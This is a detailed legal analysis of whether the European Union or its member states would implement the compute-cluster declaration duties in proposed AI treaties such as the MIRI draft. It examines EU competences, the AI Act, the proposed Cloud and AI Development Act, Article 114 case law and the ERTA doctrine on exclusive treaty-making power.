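# Who would implement AI treaty compute reporting in Europe: the European Union or its member states

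## What a cluster declaration duty is, and why Europe is a special case

An AI treaty is a proposed international agreement that would limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence. Several drafts focus on hardware, because governments can find and count chips far more easily than they can inspect software. Companies train the largest AI systems on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, installed together in data centres and wired to share one task. The drafts would have each party tell an international organisation, the treaty body, where the large clusters on its territory are. This information would come from cluster declarations, in which operators report each cluster's location, owner and capacity to a public authority, which passes the report on to the treaty body.

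In most countries, the national government would sign the treaty and implement it. In Europe, it is unsettled how the European Union and its 27 member states would divide these tasks. The EU makes laws and concludes treaties of its own, and two founding treaties define its powers. Neither the Treaty on European Union (TEU) nor the longer and more detailed Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) mentions AI chips.

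### The duty in the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has proposed a detailed version of the duty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with commentary, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The agreement is meant to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans until someone knows how to build it safely. Parties would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and would need the coalition's approval for runs above 10^22. Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are, which Article V addresses.

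The duty covers any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. The threshold is therefore 15,840 TFLOP/s. The same number is also the rating of one H100 in Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each input (990 × 16). The cluster threshold on that scale is 253,440, so a legislator who copied 15,840 with the wrong unit would end up regulating single chips.

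The draft also defines which chips belong together, since otherwise an operator could split a large cluster into small ones on paper. Chips form one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their operator has networked them to run workloads together. Because the threshold is "greater than 16", three servers with eight H100s each in one building would count, but two would not, since they hold exactly 16.

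Chips used for joint workloads count together at any distance, which is awkward for Europe because a cluster can span a national border. If a company runs ten H100s in Aachen and ten more across the Dutch border in Maastricht, and uses them for the same jobs, they form a covered cluster. But a German authority and a Dutch authority that each looked only at its own territory would see ten chips and no duty to declare.

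The threshold is low enough that the duty would reach universities and mid-sized companies as well as the owners of giant data centres. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take about a week to complete a training run of 10^22 operations and two years to complete one of 10^24, so a prohibited run would be impractical for anyone below the threshold.

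Those smaller operators are also harder to find. Data centres with 100,000 chips are difficult to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and they expect finding those below 100 to be quite difficult. For small clusters, a government has to rely on operators to declare them, with sales records and inspections as support. It needs domestic law for all of these.

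Everyone who holds a cluster above the threshold would declare it to the domestic authorities. The party would then send a register of all clusters in its jurisdiction to the treaty body, which in this draft is the Coalition Technical Body. The register is due within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and must be updated at least every 90 days. It must give the location of the chips, their type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Capacity can be calculated from type and quantity. The register does not have to name the owner, but a domestic law would surely require this, since an authority needs to know whom to ask and whom to fine.

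Parties must also announce any planned transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead, and the treaty body must approve it. If the chips move from one party to another, both parties must coordinate routing, custody and receipt with the treaty body. Sending servers by lorry from Belgium to the Netherlands would be an international transfer if the two countries were separate parties, but a domestic one if the EU were the only party.

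### A second draft, and who could sign either

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* closely resembles the MIRI agreement. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The two drafts have the same cluster definition, register contents and deadlines, but under the *Tentative Draft* parties would report instead to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The agency would have a conference in which every party has one vote, and a fifteen-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In the MIRI draft, the governing council consists at first of only the United States and China, and amendments need only the consent of its members.

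The two designs would give Europe very different levels of representation. Under the website's text, if the 27 member states joined separately, they would have 27 votes in the conference, and France would sit on the council by right. If a single party represented them all, it would have one vote unless the negotiators agreed on another weighting. Under the MIRI text, no European government would have a vote at the start, however many joined.

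Neither draft lets the EU join. Both preambles refer to "the States concluding" the text. The website's draft has no clause under which an organisation of states could accede, and the MIRI draft's articles on the coalition, revision and withdrawal contain none either. An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also treats states as the parties. It would be open for signature to all states and would have each state report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware", but it gives no figure for what counts as large.

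The omission of the EU from both texts is not evidence of a policy on Europe. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which only states can join, and the *Tentative Draft* states that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". Negotiators could open either text to the EU by adding one article. Otherwise, the EU would have to work through its member states, as it already does with other states-only treaties.

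### No government has proposed it yet

All three texts are private proposals. MIRI presents its draft as an example of what governments could agree on. In the conference version, published in July 2026 under the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. As of the start of December 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed a text with a cluster declaration duty.

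The MIRI agreement makes no sense without the United States, which has been moving the other way. Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) covers President Trump's September speech to the UN General Assembly. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Washington and Beijing have agreed on or discussed narrower measures. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents want humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. Since September, the two governments have also discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply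 chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) notes that it was not yet working in mid-November.

Elsewhere there is more appetite for rules, but little sign so far of rules about chips. In late September Singapore called for a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports the foreign minister's view that it is too late to ask for a pause and that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states only to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 2026). Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 for a "Manchester" accord. The accord's four themes, as listed in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*The world faces a turning point*, 2026), do not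 include a register of clusters. They are human intervention when systems go astray, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent evaluation of models, and beneficial use.

The timing of any such duty is therefore unknown, but the legal work in Europe would have to start early. The MIRI draft gives parties 120 days from entry into force to deliver a complete register, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to adoption.

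### Four decisions that an ordinary state takes at home

A treaty of this kind binds governments, and a data centre company has no duty to declare anything until domestic law imposes one. Scher and colleagues give an American precedent. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, but private firms had nothing to obey until Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce issued regulations. Carrying out a clause such as "each Party shall declare" therefore involves four separate tasks: becoming party to the treaty, writing the law that binds operators, collecting their declarations, and punishing operators that fail to declare.

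For Japan or Canada, all four answers would lie within the country. In Europe, the Union and its member states often both take part in international agreements. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that three member states (Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands) and the European Commission, the Union's executive, were expected to sign it a week later. That declaration concerns secure supplies and the theft of technology and creates no register. Under a cluster declaration duty, the other parties would want to know which of these signatories owed them the data.

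No single rule in the EU's founding treaties settles whether the EU or its member states would implement compute reporting. The starting point is Article 5 TEU, which lets the EU act only where the member states have given it the power to do so, known as a competence. All other powers stay with the member states. The EU must name a legal basis for every law it passes, meaning the article of the founding treaties that gives it the power, and the Court of Justice can annul a law that lacks one.

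Some competences are exclusive, so that only the EU may legislate, and member states may act only if the EU empowers them or in order to implement EU acts. The list in Article 3(1) TFEU is short: the customs union, trade policy towards the rest of the world, monetary policy for the euro countries, the competition rules that the internal market needs, and the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy. Most of what the EU does falls under shared competence, which includes energy, the environment and the internal market, the area in which goods and services cross borders freely. In these fields a member state may legislate to the extent that the EU has not done so. A general duty to declare computing clusters does not obviously belong on the exclusive list, so on a first look both levels could write the law. (The power to conclude treaties follows some additional rules, and the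 EU can hold it exclusively even where it shares the power to legislate at home.)

If the EU did legislate, the Commission would propose the text. The Council, where ministers of the 27 governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament would then both have to adopt it. The law could be a regulation or a directive. A regulation applies directly and in full in every member state, so an operator in Tallinn and an operator in Lisbon would face the same threshold and the same deadline. A directive sets a result that each state must reach through its own legislation. Each of the 27 national parliaments would then write its own cluster law, often with about two years to do it, and some might add requirements beyond those in the directive.

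Under the MIRI draft, whoever writes the implementing rules might also have to update them quickly. In an emergency, the head of its treaty body may immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered, for thirty days, and Scher and colleagues already mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later figure. National parliaments could hardly legislate that fast. EU laws can authorise the Commission to update technical details within set limits, which is quicker than passing a new law, but thirty days would still be tight.

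National authorities carry out most EU law. Article 291(1) TFEU obliges the member states to adopt the national measures needed to implement binding EU acts, and in practice their authorities receive the forms, send the inspectors and impose the fines. In data protection, for example, national regulators enforce a single EU regulation. In competition law, however, the Commission investigates companies and fines them itself. An EU law on clusters could follow either model, or could send declarations to an EU body and leave fines to the member states. The AI treaty drafts give no guidance on this choice. The *Tentative Draft* requires each party to have a domestic agency with power to impose penalties, but only for forbidden research, and its article on clusters does not specify what happens to an operator that fails to declare.

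The four questions can therefore have different answers. If only states may join the treaty, Belgium could become a party while the Council and Parliament adopt the regulation that implements it. A university in Leuven would then file its declaration with a Belgian authority, which would fine it for failing to file. Belgium would answer to the treaty body for the register, but it could not change a badly drawn threshold alone, because the threshold would be set in EU law. If the EU were the party instead and everything else stayed the same, the EU would owe the treaty body a complete register, which it could only assemble from what 27 authorities send in. If one of them sent nothing, the Commission could take that state to the Court of Justice, but that procedure tends to last years, and the next update of the register would be due within 90 days.

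## Whether EU law covers cluster declarations now, and whether it could

No current EU law requires owners of AI clusters to report how many AI chips they hold. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest. It requires developers of AI models to report how much computation they used, but it does not cover the companies that own the hardware. Requiring cluster declarations would therefore take a new law, or at least a new chapter in an existing one. The most likely legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to improve the internal market.

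### What the AI Act collects about compute

The relevant rules are in Chapter V of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. These models can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 51 creates a more strictly regulated class for the most capable ones, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the capabilities that define this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above a tenth of that amount, so a developer could break the AI treaty without reaching the Act's threshold.

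The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will (Article 52). According to a recital to the Act, providers reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can often know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission decides and publishes a list of the models in the systemic-risk class.

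Providers of smaller general-purpose models do not have to notify, but most must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, this documentation includes the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

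Such a file allows a rough guess at the hardware. If a provider documents 5 × 10^24 operations over 70 days, the chips must have averaged about 8.3 × 10^17 operations per second, roughly the output of 2,100 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. But the figures would not show whether the chips were in Finland or in Texas, who owned them, or what they did for the rest of the year.

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V against providers of general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. It can demand documents and further information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. It has also been able to fine providers under Article 101 since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that gives false or incomplete answers risks the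 same fine.

The AI Office could probably ask a provider where it trained a model. Article 55 requires providers in the stricter class to protect the model's "physical infrastructure" against cyberattacks, and an official can hardly check this without knowing where the infrastructure is. But the Commission can request information under Article 91 only to help it assess whether the provider complies with the Act, so it could not use these requests to compile a register for a treaty body.

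The AI omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems by a year or more. It seems to have left the compute rules in Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. Those articles had applied since August 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide that lists eleven changes, states that the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force.

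The omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, according to a European Parliament summary. National authorities keep some cases, notably where a sector has its own supervisor. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which in EU product law include unannounced inspections. This moves supervision further towards Brussels, but it still covers AI systems and models.

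### Why hardware owners fall outside the Act

The gap comes from the Act's definitions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text, which defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name. An "operator" is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer (a user of an AI system), authorised representative, importer or distributor. Owning chips and renting them out does not make a company any of these.

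A Finnish company that owns 10,000 H100s and leases them all to an American AI developer would have to declare the cluster under the MIRI draft, whether or not anyone was using it, but would not have to report anything to the Commission under the AI Act. The developer could pass 10^25 operations on that cluster in about twelve days, at the speed the MIRI draft assumes, and would then have to notify the Commission of the model. A university with 17 H100s would need nearly twenty years to reach 10^25 operations.

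The Act may not cover even the developer. The text from Osborne Clarke shows that it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, or to models that serve only scientific research. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are also excluded. A company that trained a very large model in Europe and kept it for itself might therefore have no duty to report it, although that model would be at least as relevant to an AI treaty as one on sale. A Californian company that trains in Texas and sells in Europe, however, must notify the Commission, even though none of its chips would belong in a European register.

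The Commission could not close the gap by itself. Article 290 TFEU allows a law to give the Commission the power to amend or supplement that law's "non-essential elements", within limits the law must define. The AI Act uses this mechanism for its 10^25 threshold. If technical progress justified it, the Commission could lower the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act, and more models would enter the stricter class. But the duty to notify would still fall on model providers, however low the threshold.

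The Commission also has a delegated power to update Annex XI as technology develops. It could perhaps add the type and location of the chips to the documentation that providers keep, which is the closest it could get to a cluster register without a new law. The information would be incomplete, because the AI Office would see the documentation only on request and would learn nothing about clusters that had never trained a general-purpose model for the EU market.

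Requiring every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents to declare them would bind a new group of people for a new purpose. In a 2012 case on the surveillance of the EU's sea borders (C-355/10), the Court of Justice held that only the legislature can adopt rules that require political choices between conflicting interests. That case concerned an older type of Commission power, but Article 290 sets the same limit on delegated acts. If the Commission imposed cluster declarations by delegated act, a data centre company would have a good chance of getting them annulled.

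Once a proper law existed, delegated acts could still be used to adjust its threshold. Under the AI Act, Parliament and Council have three months to object to a delegated act before it takes effect. That is too slow for the emergency changes that the MIRI draft allows. Some EU laws have an urgency procedure, in which a delegated act applies at once and the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or Council objects. A law on clusters would need a similar procedure.

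### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU is already negotiating a law on computing capacity itself, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The European Commission proposed it on 3 June to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud providers, three of which control over 70% of the European market. Member states where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", where permits may take no longer than 12 months. The proposal would also rate cloud services on four levels of independence from non-EU countries and require public bodies to buy services with at least the lowest rating.

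Article 15 is the provision closest to a cluster register. It requires the Commission to monitor the EU's available compute capacity, the demand for data centres and the gap between the two, but it does not oblige operators to supply figures. The Commission would have to rely on market studies, information from member states and what data centres already report about their energy use. This would produce an estimate of total capacity, whereas a treaty body needs an entry for each cluster. The Commission's purpose is also different, since it wants to find where Europe has too few data centres.

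The proposal leaves most enforcement to the member states, unlike Chapter V of the AI Act. A cloud company would apply to the authority of the country where it is established. The other countries' authorities would have 60 days to object to a draft approval, and if the first authority insisted on it, any of them could ask the Commission for a binding decision. Member states would set the penalties. Two EU laws on closely related subjects could have opposite systems of supervision, so a cluster law would have no settled EU practice to follow.

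Parliament's two lead negotiators on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act presented their draft report on 11 November 2026. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the provisional date of the committee vote and April for the full Parliament's vote. The Council must also agree, and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption. The proposal is controversial for reasons unrelated to AI treaties. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that several EU stakeholders support it, but others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

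The two negotiators want more central control than the Commission proposed. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* quotes their aim of "one common European standard, rather than 27 national ones". This refers mainly to the rating of cloud services, and neither Matheson nor techUK mentions an amendment that would make operators declare clusters. Parliament or the Council could still propose such an amendment before the law is adopted. Neither has much reason to now, because there is no treaty to implement and the law is meant to attract data centres.

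### The test for an internal market law

The Cloud and AI Development Act would rest on two articles of the TFEU. Article 173(3), on industrial policy, allows the EU to support member states' actions but not to harmonise their laws, so it could not be the basis for a binding duty. Article 114 allows harmonisation, and the Council decides by qualified majority under it, so no single government can veto the law. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114.

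The EU has even used Article 114 to join an international agreement on AI. The Council of the European Union cited it in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and provides that the EU will implement it exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. This precedent is of limited help for compute reporting because the convention largely overlaps with rules that the EU had already adopted for the internal market, and no such rules exist for compute reporting.

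A law based on Article 114 must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for the internal market. In *Tobacco Advertising* (C-376/98), decided in 2000, Germany challenged a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and the Court annulled it. It is not enough that national rules differ and might in theory hinder trade. The EU may act before obstacles to trade arise, but only if they are likely to arise and the law is designed to prevent them. If the law aims to remove distortions of competition, the distortions must be appreciable.

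The Court annulled the directive because much of it had no connection with trade between member states. A ban on tobacco advertising in magazines might have been acceptable, because magazines cross borders and some countries already restricted such advertising, but banning it on ashtrays and parasols in cafés did not help trade. The directive also lacked a clause guaranteeing that products which complied with it could circulate freely. The Court did accept that public health could be a decisive factor in a law under this article, as long as the law also met the internal market conditions.

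The question is whether security can play that role for cluster declarations too. The Court gave a fairly encouraging answer in 2009, in the data retention case (C-301/06). After the terrorist attacks in New York, Madrid and London, several member states had made telephone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications. The EU then adopted a directive that required storage in every member state for six months to two years. Ireland argued that the directive's main purpose was to fight crime, so the internal market was the wrong legal basis.

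The Court ruled against Ireland, finding that the national rules differed substantially, that storage was expensive for companies, and that the differences would probably grow as more countries legislated. It also noted that the directive regulated only what companies had to do and left police access to the records to other laws.

That last point could cause trouble for a cluster law. In 2006 the Court annulled the EU's approval of an agreement under which airlines gave American border authorities access to passenger records (C-317/04). The Council had based the approval on the predecessor of Article 114. In the data retention judgment, the Court distinguished the airline case because the airlines did not need to transfer the data to provide their services, and the purpose of the transfer was public security. A cluster declaration also ends up with a body outside the EU that wants it for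 security reasons, so an opponent of the law would surely cite the airline case.

One way around this would be to use two acts. A law under Article 114 could set the same rules throughout the EU for what operators record and report, and a separate act could cover passing the reports on. But the EU has not always thought this necessary. Its regulation on drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, rests on the predecessor of Article 114 and helps to implement a UN convention. Companies report their transactions within the EU to national authorities, which report to the Commission. The Commission then sends a yearly summary to the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug conventions. Cluster declarations could be passed on in the same way, although a list of sites with serial numbers is much more sensitive than a yearly summary.

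The 2019 firearms case (C-482/17) is more recent and concerned security even more directly. After terrorist attacks in Paris and elsewhere, the EU had tightened its firearms directive and banned some semi-automatic weapons for civilians. The Czech Republic argued that the changes were about preventing crime and terrorism and did not help trade. The Court looked at the amended directive as a whole. It reasoned that the original version had made it easier to move guns legally between member states, and that a legislature that has opened up a market must be able to adjust the safety rules when circumstances change.

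This reasoning is of limited use for a free-standing law on clusters, because AI chips already circulate in the internal market without special rules and the EU has never had to open that market up. The judgment would offer more support if the duty were added to an existing internal market law, such as the AI Act. The Cloud and AI Development Act, once adopted, would probably fit better because its subject is data centres. If Parliament and Council adopt it in 2027, the legal case for a later cluster register will be somewhat stronger.

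### The objection that a register does nothing for trade

Opponents could argue that Article 114 is the wrong legal basis for a cluster register, because the register's purpose is to help an international organisation check that nobody is training forbidden models. A cloud company in Lyon can already sell computing time in Prague, and the duty to register would add a new cost without making such sales easier. No member state appears to have a cluster register of its own, so there are also no differences between national laws for the EU to remove.

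If an AI treaty bound all 27 member states and there were no EU law, each would have to pass its own implementing law, and those laws would differ. The treaty drafts fix the threshold and the contents of the register but leave many other questions open. One country might require the owner of the chips to declare them, while another might require the company that rents them to do so. Deadlines and inspection rules could also differ, and fines could vary widely. A company with clusters in nine countries would have to follow nine sets of rules. This resembles the data retention case, where the Court accepted that existing differences would become worse.

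The Court might not regard the differences between national laws as an appreciable distortion, because filling in a few extra forms costs little compared with a cluster that costs $500,000 or more. The treaty would also make the national laws more alike than the data retention laws had been. If only declarations were at stake, the argument for Article 114 would be plausible but not overwhelming.

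The rules on moving chips make the case for an EU law much stronger. If the member states were separate parties, the MIRI draft's 14-day notice and approval would apply to every transfer between them, which would plainly obstruct the free movement of goods. An EU law could not change the treaty, but it could replace 27 national procedures with one and forbid member states to add conditions. A 2009 directive on the same legal basis similarly simplified the licences for transferring military equipment between member states. A cluster law that covered transfers as well as declarations, and guaranteed free movement for declared chips, would avoid the main defects of the tobacco directive.

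Timing is a further difficulty. Until there is a treaty, the danger of 27 different laws is only theoretical, and *Tobacco Advertising* does not allow the EU to legislate against such a danger. But once a treaty is in force, the 120-day deadline for the first register is already running. The best time to propose the law would be just after the member states had signed, or had clearly decided to sign, when national laws would be likely but few would exist. The Court would probably uphold a law proposed then, because it has annulled few laws on this ground since 2000 and has twice accepted security as a motive.

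### Whether an EU body could collect the declarations

Article 114 speaks of bringing national laws closer together, but it also allows the EU to apply rules itself rather than leave that to national authorities. The Court decided this in 2014, in the short selling case (C-270/12). Short sellers sell shares that they have borrowed, or have yet to borrow, in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban such trades and to order traders to report their positions when the trades threatened the stability of the financial system.

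The United Kingdom argued that Article 114 could not support EU agency decisions that bind individual companies. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, agreed. The judges disagreed and held that the legislature may give powers to an agency where a task requires technical expertise and a quick response. ESMA's powers also had clear limits. It could act only if a threat had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately, and its measures lapsed after three months unless it renewed them.

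An EU body could therefore receive cluster declarations directly. A more cautious design would follow the ESMA model closely. Operators would report to their national authority, and if that authority failed to pass on their declarations, the EU body could order the operators to report directly to the EU body. The EU could then complete the register without first winning a court case against a member state that sends nothing.

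The AI Office would be an easier choice than a new agency. It is part of the Commission, and under Article 291(2) TFEU, EU laws give the Commission implementing powers where they need to be applied uniformly. Chapter V of the AI Act, which rests on Article 114, already makes the Commission the sole enforcer for general-purpose models. The office lacks a legal mandate for hardware and, presumably, enough inspectors to visit university server rooms in 27 countries.

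### Trade policy and the reserve clause

Two other articles might serve as a legal basis. One is Article 207 TFEU, which gives the EU exclusive competence over trade with the rest of the world. The EU already uses it to control exports of sensitive technology, and it would suit the part of an AI treaty that deals with chips entering or leaving the EU. But the Court requires a specific link with international trade, and a register of stationary equipment hardly has one. An operator that installs a cluster in Leipzig and never moves it is not trading with anyone abroad. Drug precursors are again a useful model, because the EU has one regulation for trade in them inside the internal market and another, based on its trade policy powers, for imports and exports.

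Article 352 TFEU lets the EU act when action is needed to reach one of the founding treaties' objectives and no other article gives it the power. Using it would avoid the argument about obstacles to trade. However, the Council must decide unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent. The German government cannot vote in favour until the German parliament has passed a law allowing it to. With 27 potential vetoes, the EU would be unlikely to meet a 120-day deadline. Article 352 is also unavailable if Article 114, the internal market power, is sufficient, so the Commission would almost certainly try Article 114 first.

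### Subsidiarity and proportionality

Even with a sound legal basis, the EU must meet two more conditions before it can use a shared competence. The first is subsidiarity. Under Article 5(3) TEU, the EU may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim on their own and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action.

A sceptical national parliament would point out that a cluster is a building full of machines, which local officials are best placed to count. That is a fair argument for national inspections but a weaker one for national definitions, because a cluster that spans a border, like the one in Aachen and Maastricht, could escape both registers unless the two countries applied the same rule and exchanged data. The EU also has an interest in preventing governments from attracting data centres with lax enforcement. In its proposal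 for the Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission already defends EU action on data centres as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom".

National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposal on subsidiarity grounds. Each parliament has two votes, and if objections reach a third of the total, normally 18 of 54, the Commission must review the proposal, though it may keep it. The Court can also annul a law for breach of subsidiarity, but it has apparently never done so. The main obstacle is the eight-week wait, which would take up nearly half of the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows unless the institutions treated the proposal as urgent or started before the treaty entered into force.

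Proportionality, the second condition, means that a law must not go further than its aim requires. The Court gives the legislature wide discretion on this, particularly on technical questions, and would probably accept even a threshold as low as 16 H100-equivalents if the treaty prescribed it. Anything the EU added, such as the owner's name, a lower threshold or criminal penalties, would need its own justification. The law could also make reporting easier for small operators. For example, a university with three servers could file a short form and update it only when something changed, while the national authority confirmed the entry to the treaty body every 90 days.

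Fundamental rights are the greater risk. The data retention directive survived the dispute about its legal basis, but the Court annulled it in 2014 because it required records about practically everyone in Europe without adequate safeguards (C-293/12). Data on chips are far less intimate than telephone records, but a register would contain trade secrets and sometimes the names of individual owners. In 2022 the Court struck down a rule that had opened registers of company owners to the general public, while authorities kept their access (C-37/20). A cluster register that only authorities and the treaty body could read would be much easier to defend in court and less useful to thieves and saboteurs.

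## When the EU alone may conclude an AI treaty

The EU can probably already join a treaty that includes a duty to declare computing clusters, but so can its member states. If the EU first adopted its own law on clusters, the member states would lose the power to conclude a treaty on the same subject. This follows from the ERTA rule, which the Court of Justice laid down in 1971. The EU has so far applied the rule to one agreement on AI, and concluded that it alone could become a party.

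### Where the power comes from

Article 216(1) TFEU allows the EU to conclude an agreement with other countries or an international organisation in four situations. The first is when the EU's founding treaties provide for the agreement, as they do for trade deals. The second is when a binding EU act provides for it. The third is when the agreement is necessary to achieve one of the EU's objectives within the framework of its policies. The fourth is when the agreement is likely to affect "common rules", meaning laws the EU has already adopted, or to alter their scope.

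Neither the founding treaties nor any EU act provides for an agreement on AI clusters. The EU would therefore have to argue that joining was necessary for its objectives, for example to stop 27 national cluster laws from dividing the internal market. It would not need to legislate first. In 2017, the Court of Justice rejected Germany's argument that the EU could not take a position on amendments to an international rail convention in areas where it had no rules of its own (C-600/14). But the EU would share this power with the member states, so they could still join the treaty themselves.

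Article 3(2) TFEU gives the EU exclusive power to conclude an international agreement in three cases, including when an EU legislative act provides for the agreement. No cluster law exists yet, but the drafters of one could give the EU this power by adding an article under which it concludes agreements on cluster declarations.

The EU alone may also conclude an agreement when it must do so to use its internal powers at all. The Court has kept this case very narrow. It comes from Opinion 1/76, which concerned a 1970s plan to pay barge owners on the Rhine and Moselle to take surplus vessels out of service. Swiss barges used the same rivers, so a law for EU barges alone would not have worked. Clusters are different, because the EU can make a data centre in Leipzig declare its chips whether or not Switzerland does the same.

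In the remaining case, which matters most in practice, the EU alone may conclude an agreement "in so far as its conclusion may affect common rules or alter their scope". Article 216(1) uses almost the same words, so an effect on common rules gives the EU the power to conclude the agreement and also makes that power exclusive.

### The lorry drivers' case

The European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA) limits how long lorry and bus crews may drive before they rest. Five of the six countries then in the European Community, the EU's predecessor, signed a first version in 1962. Too few countries ratified it, and negotiations resumed in 1967. In 1969 the Community adopted a regulation on the same subject. A year later, its ministers agreed in the Council that the six governments would finish the negotiations together and each conclude the agreement for itself. The Commission took the Council to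 court (Case 22/70).

The Community's founding treaty then gave it no express power to conclude transport agreements. The Court held that such a power could also arise from laws the Community had passed. Once the Community had adopted common rules, the member states could no longer, "individually or even collectively", accept obligations towards non-member countries that affected those rules. Otherwise, a government could undo a Community law by agreeing to conflicting terms with a country such as Switzerland.

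The Commission nevertheless lost the case. Much of the negotiation had taken place before the 1969 regulation, when the member states still had the power to negotiate. The Court accepted that changing negotiators so late might have jeopardised the agreement, and it let the six governments finish negotiating on the Community's behalf and in its interest.

### How the Court compares a treaty with EU law

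The ERTA judgment left open how much a treaty must overlap with EU law before only the EU may conclude it. The Court gave the fullest answer in Opinion 1/03, from 2006, which concerned a new version of the Lugano Convention. The convention settles which country's courts hear a cross-border civil dispute and when other countries must enforce their judgments. The EU already had a regulation on these matters for its member states. The Court found that only the EU could conclude the convention, and it explained what to compare when assessing overlap.

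The comparison starts with the areas that the treaty and EU rules cover. For the EU to have exclusive competence, it is enough that its rules already cover the treaty's area to a large extent, even if the treaty would not contradict them. In Case C-114/12 (2014), the Council and the member states had decided to negotiate a convention on broadcasters' rights jointly with the Commission, arguing that some of the rights under discussion went beyond existing EU directives. The Court annulled their decision because the directives covered most of the area. It also held that whoever claims exclusive competence must supply evidence for it, based on a specific comparison of the planned agreement with EU law.

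The nature of the EU rules also matters. If they set only minimum standards, a member state can often accept a stricter treaty without affecting them. The Court reasoned this way in 1993 about parts of a convention on chemicals at work (Opinion 2/91). But member states do not always keep this power when EU rules leave them a choice. Opinion 3/15 concerned the Marrakesh Treaty, which requires its parties to create copyright exceptions so that blind people can obtain accessible books. An EU directive already allowed member states to make such exceptions but did not require it, so several governments argued that they still had power over the matter. The Court disagreed in 2017 because the directive limited that choice.

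Finally, the Court considers how EU law is likely to develop, as far as this is foreseeable at the time. Opinion 1/03 includes this step but does not specify how certain the development must be. A published proposal with broad support would presumably count for more than a plan announced in a speech.

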